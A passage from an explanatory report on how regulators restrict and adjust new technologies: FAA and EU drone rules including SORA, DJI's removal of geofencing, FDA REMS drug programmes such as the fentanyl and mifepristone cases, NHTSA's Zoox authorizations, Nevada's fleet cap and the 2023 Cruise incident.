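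Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* describes an industry meeting where the overwhelming majority of operators said the proposed rule would force them to stop their current flights. They had an interest in looser terms, but their claim is plausible because the FAA agreed the terms of each waiver for a specific operation, and standard categories will not fit every operation. The FAA could reduce the problem by letting existing approvals continue while operators adapt.

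Pilots of crewed aircraft are concerned about a different part of the proposal, which would sometimes require an aircraft that does not broadcast its position to give way to a drone. There are exceptions around airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the comments in the original comment period addressed these provisions, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, and the FAA reopened comments on them in January 2026. The provisions would shift some of the cost of avoiding collisions from drone companies to private pilots, who would have to buy a broadcasting device to keep the right of way.

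### How Europe assesses each operation

The European Union sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. In the open category, people fly light drones within sight and at low height, without permission. The certified category covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, and works much like ordinary aviation, with approval of the aircraft and the operator. Flights in between fall into the specific category, where an operator usually has to assess the risk of its own flights and get an authorization.

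Most operators do this with a method called the specific operations risk assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, wrote it. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted the January 2019 edition that October, according to EASA's *Specific operation risk assessment* (2023). The current version is 2.5, and EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) uses that version's terms.

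JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out ten steps. Here they are for the same delivery company, if it flew in a European suburb with 2,000 residents per square kilometre:

| Step | What the operator does | Result for the delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes the aircraft, flights and area | Drone 2.5 metres across, top speed 30 metres per second |
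| 2 | Finds the ground risk class, from 1 to 10 | 6 |
| 3 | Subtracts points for measures that protect people below | 4, after one point for people being indoors and one for a parachute |
| 4 | Finds the air risk class, from a to d | c |
| 5 | Lowers it, if possible, by limiting the place or time of flights | b, if few aircraft fly there at the chosen hours |
| 6 | Finds how well the drone must detect and avoid aircraft | Low requirement |
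| 7 | Combines ground and air risk into an assurance level, from I to VI | III |
| 8 | Finds how reliably the drone must stay inside its area | Depends on the population next to the area, and on any crowds within 1 kilometre |
| 9 | Identifies what it must show for each of 17 safety objectives | Covers training, maintenance, design and other subjects |
| 10 | Assembles the evidence | A file for the aviation authority |

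The ground risk class in step 2 depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the population density below. Each density band is ten times the last, so flying the same drone over a downtown with 20,000 residents per square kilometre would raise the class from 6 to 7. The operator must base the class on the densest part of the area, even if the drone spends only seconds above it, so the company has a good reason to route flights around a crowded square.

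The area includes the planned route and a contingency volume around it, where a drone that has strayed should turn back. It also includes a buffer on the ground beyond that volume, where a drone that is out of control should come down. A simple rule makes the buffer as wide as the drone's flying height, so a drone at 100 metres needs 100 metres of buffer on each side. The area for a narrow corridor over a river might therefore still include people living on both banks.

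A measure usually has to cut the risk by about 90 percent to earn a point in step 3. The company gets one point for shelter because its drone is too light to break through a roof and most people are inside. It gets another if it can show that the parachute makes a crash much less harmful. If the final class is above 7, the operation does not qualify for SORA and may have to move to the certified category.

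Air risk depends on how often the drone is likely to meet a crewed aircraft. In class a airspace, such as a reserved zone, other aircraft hardly ever fly, so the drone needs no system for avoiding them. In class d, it needs a system that meets the highest standard.

### Targets, evidence and fleet size

SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. JARUS chose this figure to match the risk crewed aviation poses to bystanders. The target for mid-air collisions is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

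At the crash rate assumed earlier, and if everyone hit dies, the delivery company would cause 0.2 deaths per million hours in the suburbs, which meets the ground target, and 2 downtown, which does not.

The company could not prove this by flying. By the rule of three, it would need 3 million hours without a death to show that it met the target, which would take 100 drones about 16 years. SORA instead relies on evidence about the safeguards. An operator may declare that a low-risk safeguard works, although the authority can ask for proof. At the medium level, the operator must supply evidence, usually from tests or past flights, and at the high level an independent body must verify the claim. A safeguard is rated by its weakest part, so an excellent parachute supported only by a declaration gets the lowest rating.

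The target is a rate, so the method does not become stricter as the fleet grows. A company that exactly met the target would cause about 0.2 deaths a year with 100 drones and 1.8 with 1,000. The FAA's proposed fleet limits would restrict the total. European authorities can add conditions, including a cap on fleet size, but the method's ten steps do not produce one.

The assessment also leaves out privacy, environmental harm, damage to infrastructure and collisions between drones. JARUS expects participants in the operation to give informed consent to its risks, so the targets are meant to protect bystanders, who have not consented. A resident who objects to constant noise or cameras overhead has to rely on other laws.

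### Who keeps a drone inside its boundary

Under SORA, the operator has to show that the drone will stay in its area, and the authority can refuse the flight if the evidence is poor. A hobbyist with a camera drone usually goes through no such review but has to stay within boundaries set by law. The FAA is still adding such boundaries. In May 2026, it proposed a process for restricting drones near fixed sites, for reasons that include national security and the safety of people on the ground, while still allowing certain types of flight (FAA, 2026).

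For years, software also limited where many drones could fly. DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest maker of civilian drones, introduced its system in 2013. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot near a restricted area and would not enter it. Tom's Guide's *DJI will stop restricting its drones from flying over sensitive areas* lists runways, power plants and the White House among the zones.

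On 13 January 2025 DJI removed these blocks in the United States. Its apps now show the FAA's official zones and warn the pilot, who can dismiss the warning and fly anyway. DJI said it had built the system voluntarily when drones were new and few formal rules existed. Since then, it said, regulators had mapped the restricted areas themselves, pilots had become more knowledgeable, and new identification technology had made enforcement easier. DJI also argued that operators should have control because regulators hold them responsible for each flight. It had already made the same change in Britain, Belgium, Germany and France in January 2024, and later elsewhere in Europe.

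Critics objected to the timing. A DJI drone had just hit a firefighting aircraft over the Los Angeles wildfires, and The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) suggested that the collision cast doubt on whether some pilots can follow the rules. Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* called it surprising that DJI would make unlawful flights easier at that time. The US government was also considering a ban on DJI's products, and heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* said it was unclear whether this influenced the decision.

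The collision happened on 9 January, four days before the update, so the removal of the blocks did not cause it. If anything, it shows that the old system did not stop every dangerous flight. But DJI's reasons do not fully justify the change. Better official maps are a reason to replace DJI's own map, but the company could have done that and kept the blocks. A pilot with permission to enter a zone needs a way past a block, but DJI could have provided one only for authorized flights.

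A block is most useful against careless pilots, who do not know where the zone is or ignore a warning, because someone determined to enter can modify the software or buy a drone without it. The FAA had not required the blocks, so DJI could remove them without permission. A regulator that depends on a boundary in a manufacturer's software should write it into a rule or a permit, so that the manufacturer cannot remove it on its own.

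Remote identification, the technology DJI had in mind, works like a radio number plate. The drone broadcasts an identifying number, its own position, and the position of the operator or take-off point. Police near a stadium can use this to find the pilot, and the FAA can use it as evidence for a penalty. But the broadcast does not stop the drone, so if one flies over a wildfire, the authorities may identify the pilot only after a collision. It also helps only if someone is close enough to receive it and the pilot has not disabled it.

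The Part 108 proposal would require every drone flying under it to make this broadcast, and it would also change who is responsible for a violation. Under Part 107 an individual pilot is responsible even when a company runs the flights, according to DroneLife, while a Part 108 permit or certificate would belong to the company. A delivery firm that could lose permission for its whole fleet has more reason to keep its software's flight boundaries working than a hobbyist who doubts that anyone is monitoring flights.

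## Restricting who may prescribe, dispense and receive a drug

Limits on vehicles and drones mostly restrict how many operate and where, but the harm from a dangerous drug often depends on who takes it. A dose of a strong opioid that relieves pain in a patient who is used to opioids can kill one who is not. The FDA can limit who gets such a drug through a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS).

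### When the FDA may restrict a drug

A manufacturer submits its proposed REMS with its application for approval or, if the drug is already on sale, normally within 120 days of the FDA's request. In deciding whether a new drug needs one, the agency must consider six factors under the U.S. Code:

- how many people are likely to use the drug
- how serious their disease is
- how much the drug should help them
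- how long they will take it
- how serious its side effects are, and how often these patients would have the same problems anyway
- whether the active ingredient is new

The mildest programmes only inform patients through a leaflet or doctors through letters. The FDA needs stronger grounds to impose elements to assure safe use (ETASU), the parts of a REMS that restrict prescribing, dispensing or receipt. The drug must be effective, and the restriction must address a specific serious risk listed on its label. If the FDA first approved the drug without restrictions, it must also find that milder measures would not be enough.

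The law allows six kinds of restriction, and the FDA often combines them. The examples below are mostly from FDA guidance.

| Element | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriber training or certification | A doctor takes a course and agrees to counsel patients about the risk | A trained doctor can still prescribe to the wrong patient |
| Pharmacy certification | A pharmacy sets up a procedure for checking that doctor and patient are enrolled | The pharmacist relies on what others have recorded |
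| Limited settings | Patients receive the multiple sclerosis drug Lemtrada only in hospitals and infusion centres, because the infusion can cause life-threatening reactions | Patients who live far away may go without |
| Proof of safe-use conditions | The pharmacy needs a negative pregnancy test before it dispenses | The patient's condition can change after the test |
| Patient monitoring | Patients have regular eye tests if the drug can damage vision | Monitoring may find an injury only after it has begun |
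| Registry | The programme follows patients during treatment and sometimes afterwards | A registry records harm but does not prevent it |

None of the six sets a maximum number of patients. The FDA considers the likely number of users when it decides whether a drug needs a REMS, but after that, anyone who meets the conditions can have the drug, so exposure can keep growing.

The law also limits the restrictions the FDA can impose. A restriction must be proportionate to the risk, and the agency has 30 days after imposing it to explain publicly how it will reduce that risk. Where possible, restrictions should match those for drugs with similar risks and fit the systems that pharmacies already use. Doctors in remote areas must be able to train online or by mail at a reasonable cost.

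### One prescription from enrolment to dispensing

Suppose a patient who could become pregnant needs a drug that causes birth defects. The details differ from drug to drug, but FDA guidance on the roles of doctors, patients and pharmacists suggests a sequence like this:

| Step | Who can stop the prescription | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor trains, passes a knowledge test and enrols | The programme, by refusing certification | The doctor's certification |
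| The doctor explains the risk and enrols the patient | The doctor, or the patient by declining to sign | A signed agreement and the patient's enrolment |
| The patient takes a pregnancy test | The doctor, if the result is positive or missing | The test result |
| The doctor prescribes one month's supply | The doctor | The prescription |
| The pharmacist checks the doctor's certification, the patient's enrolment and the test | The pharmacist | The completed check |
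| The patient returns a month later | The pharmacist, until there is a new negative test | The new result |

A pharmacy must be certified before it can dispense the drug. It names a representative who completes the training and makes sure the staff are trained and follow the procedures. To check a prescription, the pharmacist phones a call centre, looks at the programme's website or uses a check built into the pharmacy's software. If the information is missing, the pharmacist may have to contact the doctor's office.

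This sequence catches a missing test or an unenrolled doctor, but is much less likely to catch a false entry. If a doctor records the wrong result, the pharmacist sees a complete file and dispenses the drug. An additional check helps only if it uses information that the earlier ones did not.

The manufacturer runs the programme, while the FDA approves the plan and reviews the company's assessments of it. This spares the agency from operating dozens of systems, but the company that runs the checks earns money from every prescription that passes them.

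A company that enrolls every patient knows exactly how many people are taking the drug. If doctors report the injuries, it can calculate a rate of harm, which many robotaxi regulators cannot do.

### From the 2007 law to today's programmes

Restricted distribution is older than the REMS. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), manufacturers' earlier risk plans included restrictions on distribution and education for patients and doctors. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 gave the FDA the power to require such measures.

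The number of programmes has changed little over the past decade, but their content has changed a lot:

| Date | Active programmes | Of these, with ETASU |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | About 75 | 39 |
| September 2022 | 60 | Not given |
| May 2023 | 63 | 59 |
| 2024 | 67 | Not given |

The 2014 figures come from AAFP's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an article for family doctors. Nearly half of the programmes then only provided information. By May 2023, 94 percent included restrictions, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*. The 2024 figure comes from RAPS's *FDA officials discuss REMS transparency efforts*. It is the most recent published count that is easy to find, though the FDA updates its public dashboard weekly.

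RAPS also reports a total of 312 programmes since the system began, so about 245 had ended by 2024. Many of those may have only provided information, and such programmes are easier to drop than restrictions that protect patients from serious injury.

The law does not give a REMS an expiry date. If the FDA misses its deadline for deciding on a proposed change, the existing programme stays in force. After three years the agency can stop requiring scheduled assessments if it finds that the company is managing the risks adequately. A restriction could then continue for decades with no date set for reconsidering it. NHTSA's exemptions, by contrast, expire after two or three years, and a manufacturer that wants to keep building must apply again.

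The programmes for thalidomide, lenalidomide and pomalidomide show why a REMS is only partly a provisional limit. Doctors prescribe these related drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and all three carry a risk of birth defects. OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FDA required changes to make the programmes easier to follow. Some patients may now take a pregnancy test at home if their doctor directs it, and the programmes drop certain patient surveys. The changes follow the programme for a related drug, iberdomide, and the revised programmes still guard against the risk of birth defects.

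Evidence can also show that a known risk needs less control than the FDA first thought. Pharma Now's *FDA Removes ERA Embryofetal Toxicity REMS Requirements* (2026), from a small trade site, reports that the FDA ended birth-defect programmes for four endothelin receptor antagonists, a class of drugs that widen blood vessels. After two decades of data on pregnancies, the agency concluded that it no longer needed a REMS to manage the risk. Two other drugs in the class kept restrictions because of liver damage. *Gastrointestinal toxicity of targeted cancer therapies in the United States* reports that the FDA also ended REMS programmes for a group of cancer cell therapies in 2025, when it decided that labels and other risk information were enough.

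The earlier test was whether anyone can name evidence that would lift a limit. These cases complicate it, because new data may show that a known harm is rarer than feared, or that doctors now manage it well without a special programme.

### Whether programmes meet their goals

In 2022 the FDA looked back at its older programmes. Two researchers, Ana Carolina da Silva Macarenco and Gita Toyserkani, took the 26 active programmes that were at least seven years old and collected the agency's latest internal verdict on each:

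| Verdict | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Meeting its goals | 9 |
| Partly meeting its goals | 4 |
| Not meeting its goals | 4 |
| Unable to determine | 9 |

Only about a third of the 26 programmes were clearly succeeding. For another third, the FDA did not have enough data at the time to tell, even though the programmes had been running for at least seven years and 17 of the 26 submitted reports every year. However, five of the nine undetermined programmes had met their goals at the previous review. Thirteen programmes had gone through major changes since their seventh year, and results from before such a change may not apply to the new version.

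A programme that meets its goals does not necessarily prevent injuries. The FDA compared each programme with goals set in advance, and a goal might be, for example, that doctors understand a risk. For a restriction to protect patients, several things have to happen in turn:

training → better knowledge → safer prescribing → fewer injuries

*REMS Logic Model* (Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato, 2025) proposes a framework for designing and evaluating programmes. A logic model is a chart that links what a programme does to the results it should produce. It is useful because an evaluator has to say which link a study measured. A survey of doctors measures knowledge and prescription records measure prescribing, but neither counts injuries.

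In 2013 the inspector general of the US health department also questioned whether programmes with ETASU were effective, and *Physician experiences* describes the evidence since then as mixed.

It is hard to do better because the FDA usually introduces a restriction for every patient at once, which leaves nobody to compare them with. A company could instead introduce a change, such as home pregnancy tests, in a few states first and compare the number of pregnancies there with the number elsewhere before extending it nationwide.

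### The fentanyl programme

The most detailed evidence on prescribing concerns TIRF medicines, which are fast-acting fentanyl products absorbed through the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock and are tolerant to them, but doctors were prescribing them to many other people. A shared programme for the products took full effect in March 2012.

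The rules required doctors and pharmacists to complete training. Patients had to enrol and sign a statement that they understood the risks. Distributors could ship only to enrolled pharmacies.

*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) examined 99,601 TIRF prescriptions from 2010 through 2014 in Medicare Part D, the federal drug insurance for older and disabled Americans. It used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before a change and compares it with what happened afterward.

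| Measure | Before March 2012 | When the programme began | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions per 100,000 members | Falling 1 percent a month | Fell 27 percent | Rose 2 percent a month |
| Share of prescriptions for patients without cancer | Falling 0.3 percent a month | No clear change | No clear change in trend |
| Share of first prescriptions for patients without known opioid tolerance | About 30 percent, with no clear trend | Fell to about 23 percent | Fell 2 percent a month |

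The programme probably caused the initial drop in TIRF prescriptions, since opioid prescriptions in general did not fall at the same time. But TIRF prescriptions began to rise again about a year later and eventually came close to their earlier level.

The programme also failed to direct the drug to cancer patients, for whom it was meant. Over the whole period, 72 percent of prescriptions went to people with no cancer diagnosis in that calendar year. When the programme began, prescriptions fell by 27 percent both for patients with cancer and for those without. When Fleischman and colleagues counted as cancer patients anyone with a diagnosis in any of the five years, the share of prescriptions going to patients without cancer fell by 7 percent at the start but then began to rise.

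The programme did better on opioid tolerance, which matters more for the immediate risk of overdose. The share of first prescriptions for patients without known tolerance fell when the programme began and kept falling. If the decline continued at that pace until the end of 2014, roughly one in ten first prescriptions still went to such patients by then.

The rules that Fleischman and colleagues describe partly explain this. Doctors had to complete training, but nobody had to send the pharmacy proof that a patient had cancer or had used opioids before. The programme certified people and then relied on their decisions, a weakness that could also affect schemes that verify users of AI models. Medicare already held records of diagnoses and earlier prescriptions, so an automatic check might have been possible for at least these patients.

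Commercial pressure may explain the later rise in prescriptions. Fewer doctors prescribed TIRF medicines after March 2012, and their number stayed low even as prescriptions recovered, so the remaining doctors wrote more prescriptions each. The rise coincided with the growth of Subsys, a fentanyl spray. According to reports that Fleischman and colleagues cite, its manufacturer used aggressive and possibly illegal sales methods and helped doctors and patients through the programme's requirements. Paperwork restricts prescribing less when a company with a financial interest helps to complete it.

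The study has limits. Medicare Part D members receive about a quarter of US prescriptions, and 79 percent of the TIRF prescriptions went to people under 65, who mostly qualify for Medicare because of disability or kidney failure. A patient who had paid cash for other opioids would wrongly appear to have no tolerance. Most importantly, the study did not count overdoses or deaths, so although it is good evidence that unsuitable patients still got the drug, it cannot show how many people the programme protected.

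### What restrictions cost patients and doctors

The fall in fentanyl prescriptions for cancer patients shows that a restriction can keep a drug from people who need it. But prescription records do not show whether a patient who went without fentanyl did well on a safer painkiller or had pain that nothing else relieved quickly enough.

Smaller obstacles add up over a long treatment. The FDA advises patients to allow extra time for refills. A patient who changes doctors may have to wait for the new one to enrol, and a student or retired person who lives in two places has to arrange tests and refills in both. Some hospitals do not stock certain restricted drugs.

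Monthly checks make these delays more likely. Suppose that 2 percent of checks fail for a reason unrelated to safety, such as a late laboratory result. Over a year of monthly refills, the chance that a patient has at least one refill delayed for such a reason is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 21 percent. Interrupting cancer treatment may do more harm than the check prevents, particularly for a patient who cannot become pregnant.

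Some companies have set up websites where a doctor's office can enrol several patients, and some programmes let other staff enter monthly results. These measures reduce the time doctors spend on paperwork without removing a safeguard, so they are usually a better first step than dropping a test.

A doctor who rarely uses a restricted drug may decide that certification is not worth the trouble, which leaves patients with fewer doctors to choose from. That loss of choice is acceptable if the doctors who drop out are the least experienced, but the fentanyl programme shows that the heaviest prescribers may be the ones who stay.

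### Generic makers and the CREATES Act

Restrictions can also keep prices high by delaying competition. A company that wants to sell a generic version of a drug has to compare it with the original, so it needs samples, which it can usually buy from a wholesaler. When the drug goes only to certified pharmacies and enrolled patients, the generic maker may have to ask the original manufacturer for samples, and that manufacturer stands to lose sales if the generic succeeds.

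U.S. law already prohibited manufacturers from using safety restrictions to block or delay the approval of a generic. But a manufacturer could still refuse to sell samples by claiming that the sale would violate its REMS. In December 2019 Congress passed the CREATES Act, which established that supplying samples to an eligible developer does not violate any REMS.

The Act also made it easier for a generic maker to run its own safety programme. Until then, the generic and the original normally had to share a single system, so the two competitors had to agree on how to run it. The FDA could waive the sharing requirement if its burden outweighed its benefit, or if the original manufacturer held a patent or trade secret over part of the system and the generic maker had tried and failed to get a licence.

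Now a generic maker can choose a separate system as long as it achieves the same level of safety. The FDA may require a shared one only if it finds that no separate system would meet the requirements. A manufacturer can therefore no longer hold up a competitor just by dragging out negotiations over a shared system. With separate systems, however, pharmacies may have to learn two procedures for essentially the same drug. To limit this duplication, the FDA can require a separate system to be open to other companies that make versions of the drug.

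The remedy addresses one abuse, but a company that designs its own restrictions still benefits if they are expensive to copy. The FDA therefore has to consider competitors as well as patients when it approves the plan.

### Mifepristone

Mifepristone is the most disputed REMS drug. The FDA approved it in 2000 to end pregnancy, and patients take it with a second drug, misoprostol. This combination is the most common form of abortion in the United States, according to CBS News' *FDA's abortion pill safety review continuing into next year*.

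The FDA once required providers to dispense mifepristone in person. In 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, it allowed doctors to prescribe the drug online and send it by mail, and in 2023 it made that change permanent. Doctors, nurses and physician assistants can all prescribe it. Patients still review and sign an agreement form.

Abortion opponents want the FDA to tighten the rules again. Gavin Oxley of Americans United for Life accuses the government of failing to reduce "the ongoing harms caused by the abortion pill". Louisiana, which is suing the FDA, argues instead that mail delivery undermines the state's abortion ban.

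The FDA, by contrast, has repeatedly reaffirmed that the drug is safe and effective. In July 2026 the agency and the drug's manufacturers asked the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, not to bring back in-person dispensing, arguing that this would disrupt the FDA's current safety review and "threaten chaos", according to Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail*. Others think the remaining restrictions already go too far. In the same month a US court ruled restrictions on the drug unlawful and ordered the FDA to reconsider them, according to Gulf News' *US court rules abortion pill restrictions 'unlawful'*.

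A safety study can settle only the factual part of the disagreement. If patients who get the drug by mail have more complications than similar patients who get it in person, that supports in-person dispensing. If the rates are the same, the requirement makes access harder without making patients safer. But Louisiana's argument does not depend on the complication rate, because even a perfectly safe drug sent by mail would undermine its ban. And people who give great weight to access might accept a slightly higher rate of complications.

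The law on REMS directs the FDA to weigh serious risks to patients against the drug's benefits and the burden on access, and does not mention the enforcement of state laws. States may still be able to impose their own restrictions. *4th Circ. Judge Wary of NC Abortion Drug Law Challenge* (McKay, 2026) reports that a judge on the Fourth Circuit appeals court, in a case about North Carolina's rules, cited earlier decisions that treat federal rules as a "floor and not a ceiling". KFF's *Louisiana v. FDA* (2026) describes growing tension between states that ban abortion and states that protect it.

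In a review that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered, the FDA is looking for unknown safety problems in a database of injuries and side effects reported by large health networks and insurers. This is a sensible way to find unexpected harms, but to justify in-person dispensing, the agency would also need to show that a harm it found is less common or less severe when patients get the drug in person.

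The evidence on the patient agreement form is better because researchers tested it in a randomised trial. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* summarises the results, which appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. One group of patients took a knowledge survey after reviewing and signing the form, and the other took it before seeing the form. Both groups had the same level of knowledge about medication abortion, so the form did not seem to teach patients anything measurable. It may still serve as a record that the patient agreed. The trial did not test whether conversations with a doctor or nurse make a difference.

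The courts have meanwhile changed the rules faster than the FDA could study them. On 1 May 2026 the Fifth Circuit reinstated the in-person dispensing requirement. Two weeks later the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to preserve online prescribing and mail delivery while the case continues, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *3 drug safety fronts to watch*. Pharmacies and patients faced two reversals in a month, neither based on new safety data. In September, Fifth Circuit judges questioned whether Louisiana had standing to sue, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit*.

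Patients can still get mifepristone by mail where state law allows it. A Fifth Circuit decision would not change this immediately, because the Supreme Court has blocked changes until the case returns to it. The FDA told a court in October that it expected to finish its safety study by mid-December 2026 and to report by March 2027. It will then decide whether to change the restrictions. CBS News' medical correspondent, Céline Gounder, has suggested the FDA could limit online prescribing or mail delivery, or allow only doctors to prescribe the drug. She thought the agency would have difficulty withdrawing approval altogether, because that would be an extraordinary step and would quickly lead to lawsuits.

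## Deciding when to widen, tighten or end a limit

Once a limited deployment has started, the agency that set the limit usually decides whether it still makes sense, mostly on the basis of reports from the company. Courts have made some of these decisions for mifepristone.

| | Exempted vehicle | California robotaxi | Drug with a REMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company reports | Crashes, monthly events and new software | Mileage and immobilised vehicles each quarter, and police notices | Periodic assessments of the programme |
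| Who reviews it | NHTSA | The DMV, and the CPUC for passenger service | The FDA |
| What leads to a change | NHTSA's judgement of safety and the public interest | The DMV's judgement of whether the risk is unreasonable | The FDA's judgement of whether the drug still needs the programme |
| Who can contest it | Anyone may petition NHTSA to change or end the exemption | The company gets a hearing if the DMV refuses or suspends its permit | The company may propose changes, and anyone may petition the FDA |

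None of these agencies has published a crash or injury rate that would automatically change a limit. A company therefore cannot know what safety record would allow it a larger fleet, and outsiders cannot easily check whether an agency treats companies equally.

### NHTSA's operational authorizations

NHTSA used to set the terms of an exemption once, for the life of the vehicle. In a letter to manufacturers dated 13 June 2025, it said this did not suit driverless vehicles, because their operations keep changing and permanent terms take a long time to write (NHTSA, 2025). It planned to put operating conditions in letters it could update, and expected to decide most exemption requests within months instead of years.

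The agency now calls these letters operational authorizations. The first one comes with the exemption, and the company can later ask to change where the vehicles operate, what they can do or any other term. Before granting the exemption, NHTSA discusses the conditions with the company, aiming to put safety first without unduly burdening the company. It puts each authorization in the public docket.

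Zoox received its first conditions with its exemption at the end of July 2026. Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s Zoox starts charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the vehicles may not use roads posted above 45 mph or drive in heavy rain, snow or thick leaves. Each vehicle must also show riders where to file a complaint with NHTSA, so the agency gets some information that does not come through Zoox.

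Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* adds that Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases and report monthly on events such as disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it identifies an imminent safety risk. Reports through September 2026 mention no change to these first conditions. Zoox announced that month that it would begin testing in Houston and San Diego, but it will start there with ordinary cars it has converted for testing, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox, Alphabet’s Waymo expand robotaxi services to more US cities*.

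The public's only chance to comment on the terms came before NHTSA had written them. In March 2026 the agency asked what types of terms it should set, and said in the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) that it might later change operational terms through public letters. If Zoox asks to drive in heavy rain, or on 55 mph roads in a new city, NHTSA can approve the request in such a letter. The company will have discussed the change with the agency beforehand, but residents may only learn about it when the letter appears in the docket.

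Taking public comments does slow decisions. After the 30-day comment period on Zoox's application, NHTSA took another 112 days to reach a decision, though it was not working only on the comments. A company that updates its software every few months could not wait that long for each change. But most changes don't need comments, so NHTSA could tighten terms or approve small changes immediately, and allow two or three weeks of comment before it approves driving in a new city, at higher speeds or in worse weather. Those changes expose new people to the vehicles or make the driving harder, and local residents may know about a hazard that NHTSA does not.

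A bigger weakness is that nobody has said what record would justify a change. According to Carrier Management (2026), NHTSA will adjust Zoox's conditions based on how the vehicles behave, but it has not published a threshold. Its power to set one is also uncertain. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA as saying in the grant that no federal performance requirements apply to driving software, and that the agency has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it decides whether to exempt a vehicle.

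The law lets NHTSA attach terms it considers appropriate, so it might be able to make a wider operating area depend on a good crash record. Without such a term, developers largely decide for themselves when their vehicles are safe enough, as Axios reported in *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Zoox has published the framework it used to decide this, which lets outsiders examine its reasoning but does not bind the company to a result. NHTSA is also funding a consortium to collect data for the first performance standards. Hunton describes this as a three-year project, so it may not finish before Zoox's exemption expires in July 2028.

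### Nevada's cap on Zoox

Zoox also needs permission from the Nevada Transportation Authority to carry passengers in Las Vegas. The state's cap on its fleet has changed quickly:

| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 65 vehicles, free rides only |
| July 2026 | 100 vehicles, paid rides allowed |
| 25 September 2026 | Cap due to expire |

Fortune (2026) describes the first two limits and reports that Zoox began charging on 10 August. Cadena 3's *Zoox, la compañía de Amazon, eliminará su límite de 100 robotaxis* gives the expiry date, which the authority had written into an updated permit.

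Paid service would have run for 46 days before the cap expired. An outside tracker estimated that Zoox had just over 30 vehicles in the city. At 50,000 miles a year each, 30 vehicles would drive about 189,000 miles in 46 days. As with the first month of Zoox's demonstration, human drivers would cover that distance without an injury crash about half the time, so the record could reveal very poor safety but could not show that the vehicles were as safe as human drivers. Zoox had also logged miles during earlier free rides, but the cap was due to expire on the same date regardless of the safety record from those rides.

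Competition may have influenced the timing. In August the authority approved paid driverless services by Tesla, Waymo and Aviari, subject to an approved ODD and other conditions (Nevada Transportation Authority, 2026). Cadena 3 reports that the permits issued that month could bring up to 7,000 robotaxis to the area within a year. It would be hard to justify holding Zoox to 100 vehicles while its rivals deployed thousands. That argument concerns fair competition, though, and a regulator could also treat companies equally by giving them all the same safety test.

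The immediate effect is probably small because Zoox was using only about a third of its allowance and said it would grow gradually. The cap would have mattered later, when the company wanted to add vehicles faster than its record justified.

### Termination and renewal

Anyone may ask NHTSA to end or modify an exemption that no longer serves the public interest or that was based on false information. The agency publishes both the petition and its response in the Federal Register. Its guidance does not require this for changes to an operational authorization.

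Termination is also a slow way to deal with dangerous vehicles, because it ends only permission to build more. To get existing vehicles off the road quickly, NHTSA would instead suspend or revoke the authorization, which it can do at its discretion.

The renewal rule is more favorable to the company, because an exemption stays in force while NHTSA considers a timely renewal application. Zoox's deadline to apply is 1 June 2028. If NHTSA took as long as it did over the first application, it would decide in May 2029, more than nine months after the exemption was due to expire. At 2,500 vehicles a year, Zoox could build about 1,900 more in that extra time.

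The rule prevents a factory from closing just because an agency is slow, but it also means the end date does not guarantee a review by then. A fairer version would let production continue at its current rate but not increase until NHTSA had decided.

### Cruise in San Francisco

In the Cruise case of 2023, a regulator had to tighten a limit in a hurry. On 10 August the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo run paid driverless services throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire department had objected, citing dozens of incidents in which driverless cars had got in its crews' way.

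A week later, a Cruise vehicle carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless vehicles by day and 150 at night. The DMV made this request eight days after another state agency had removed limits on Cruise's service.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The vehicle braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

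Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the vehicle first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the vehicle had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the full video at the meeting. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but probably had connection problems, and that nobody had told the DMV about the dragging.

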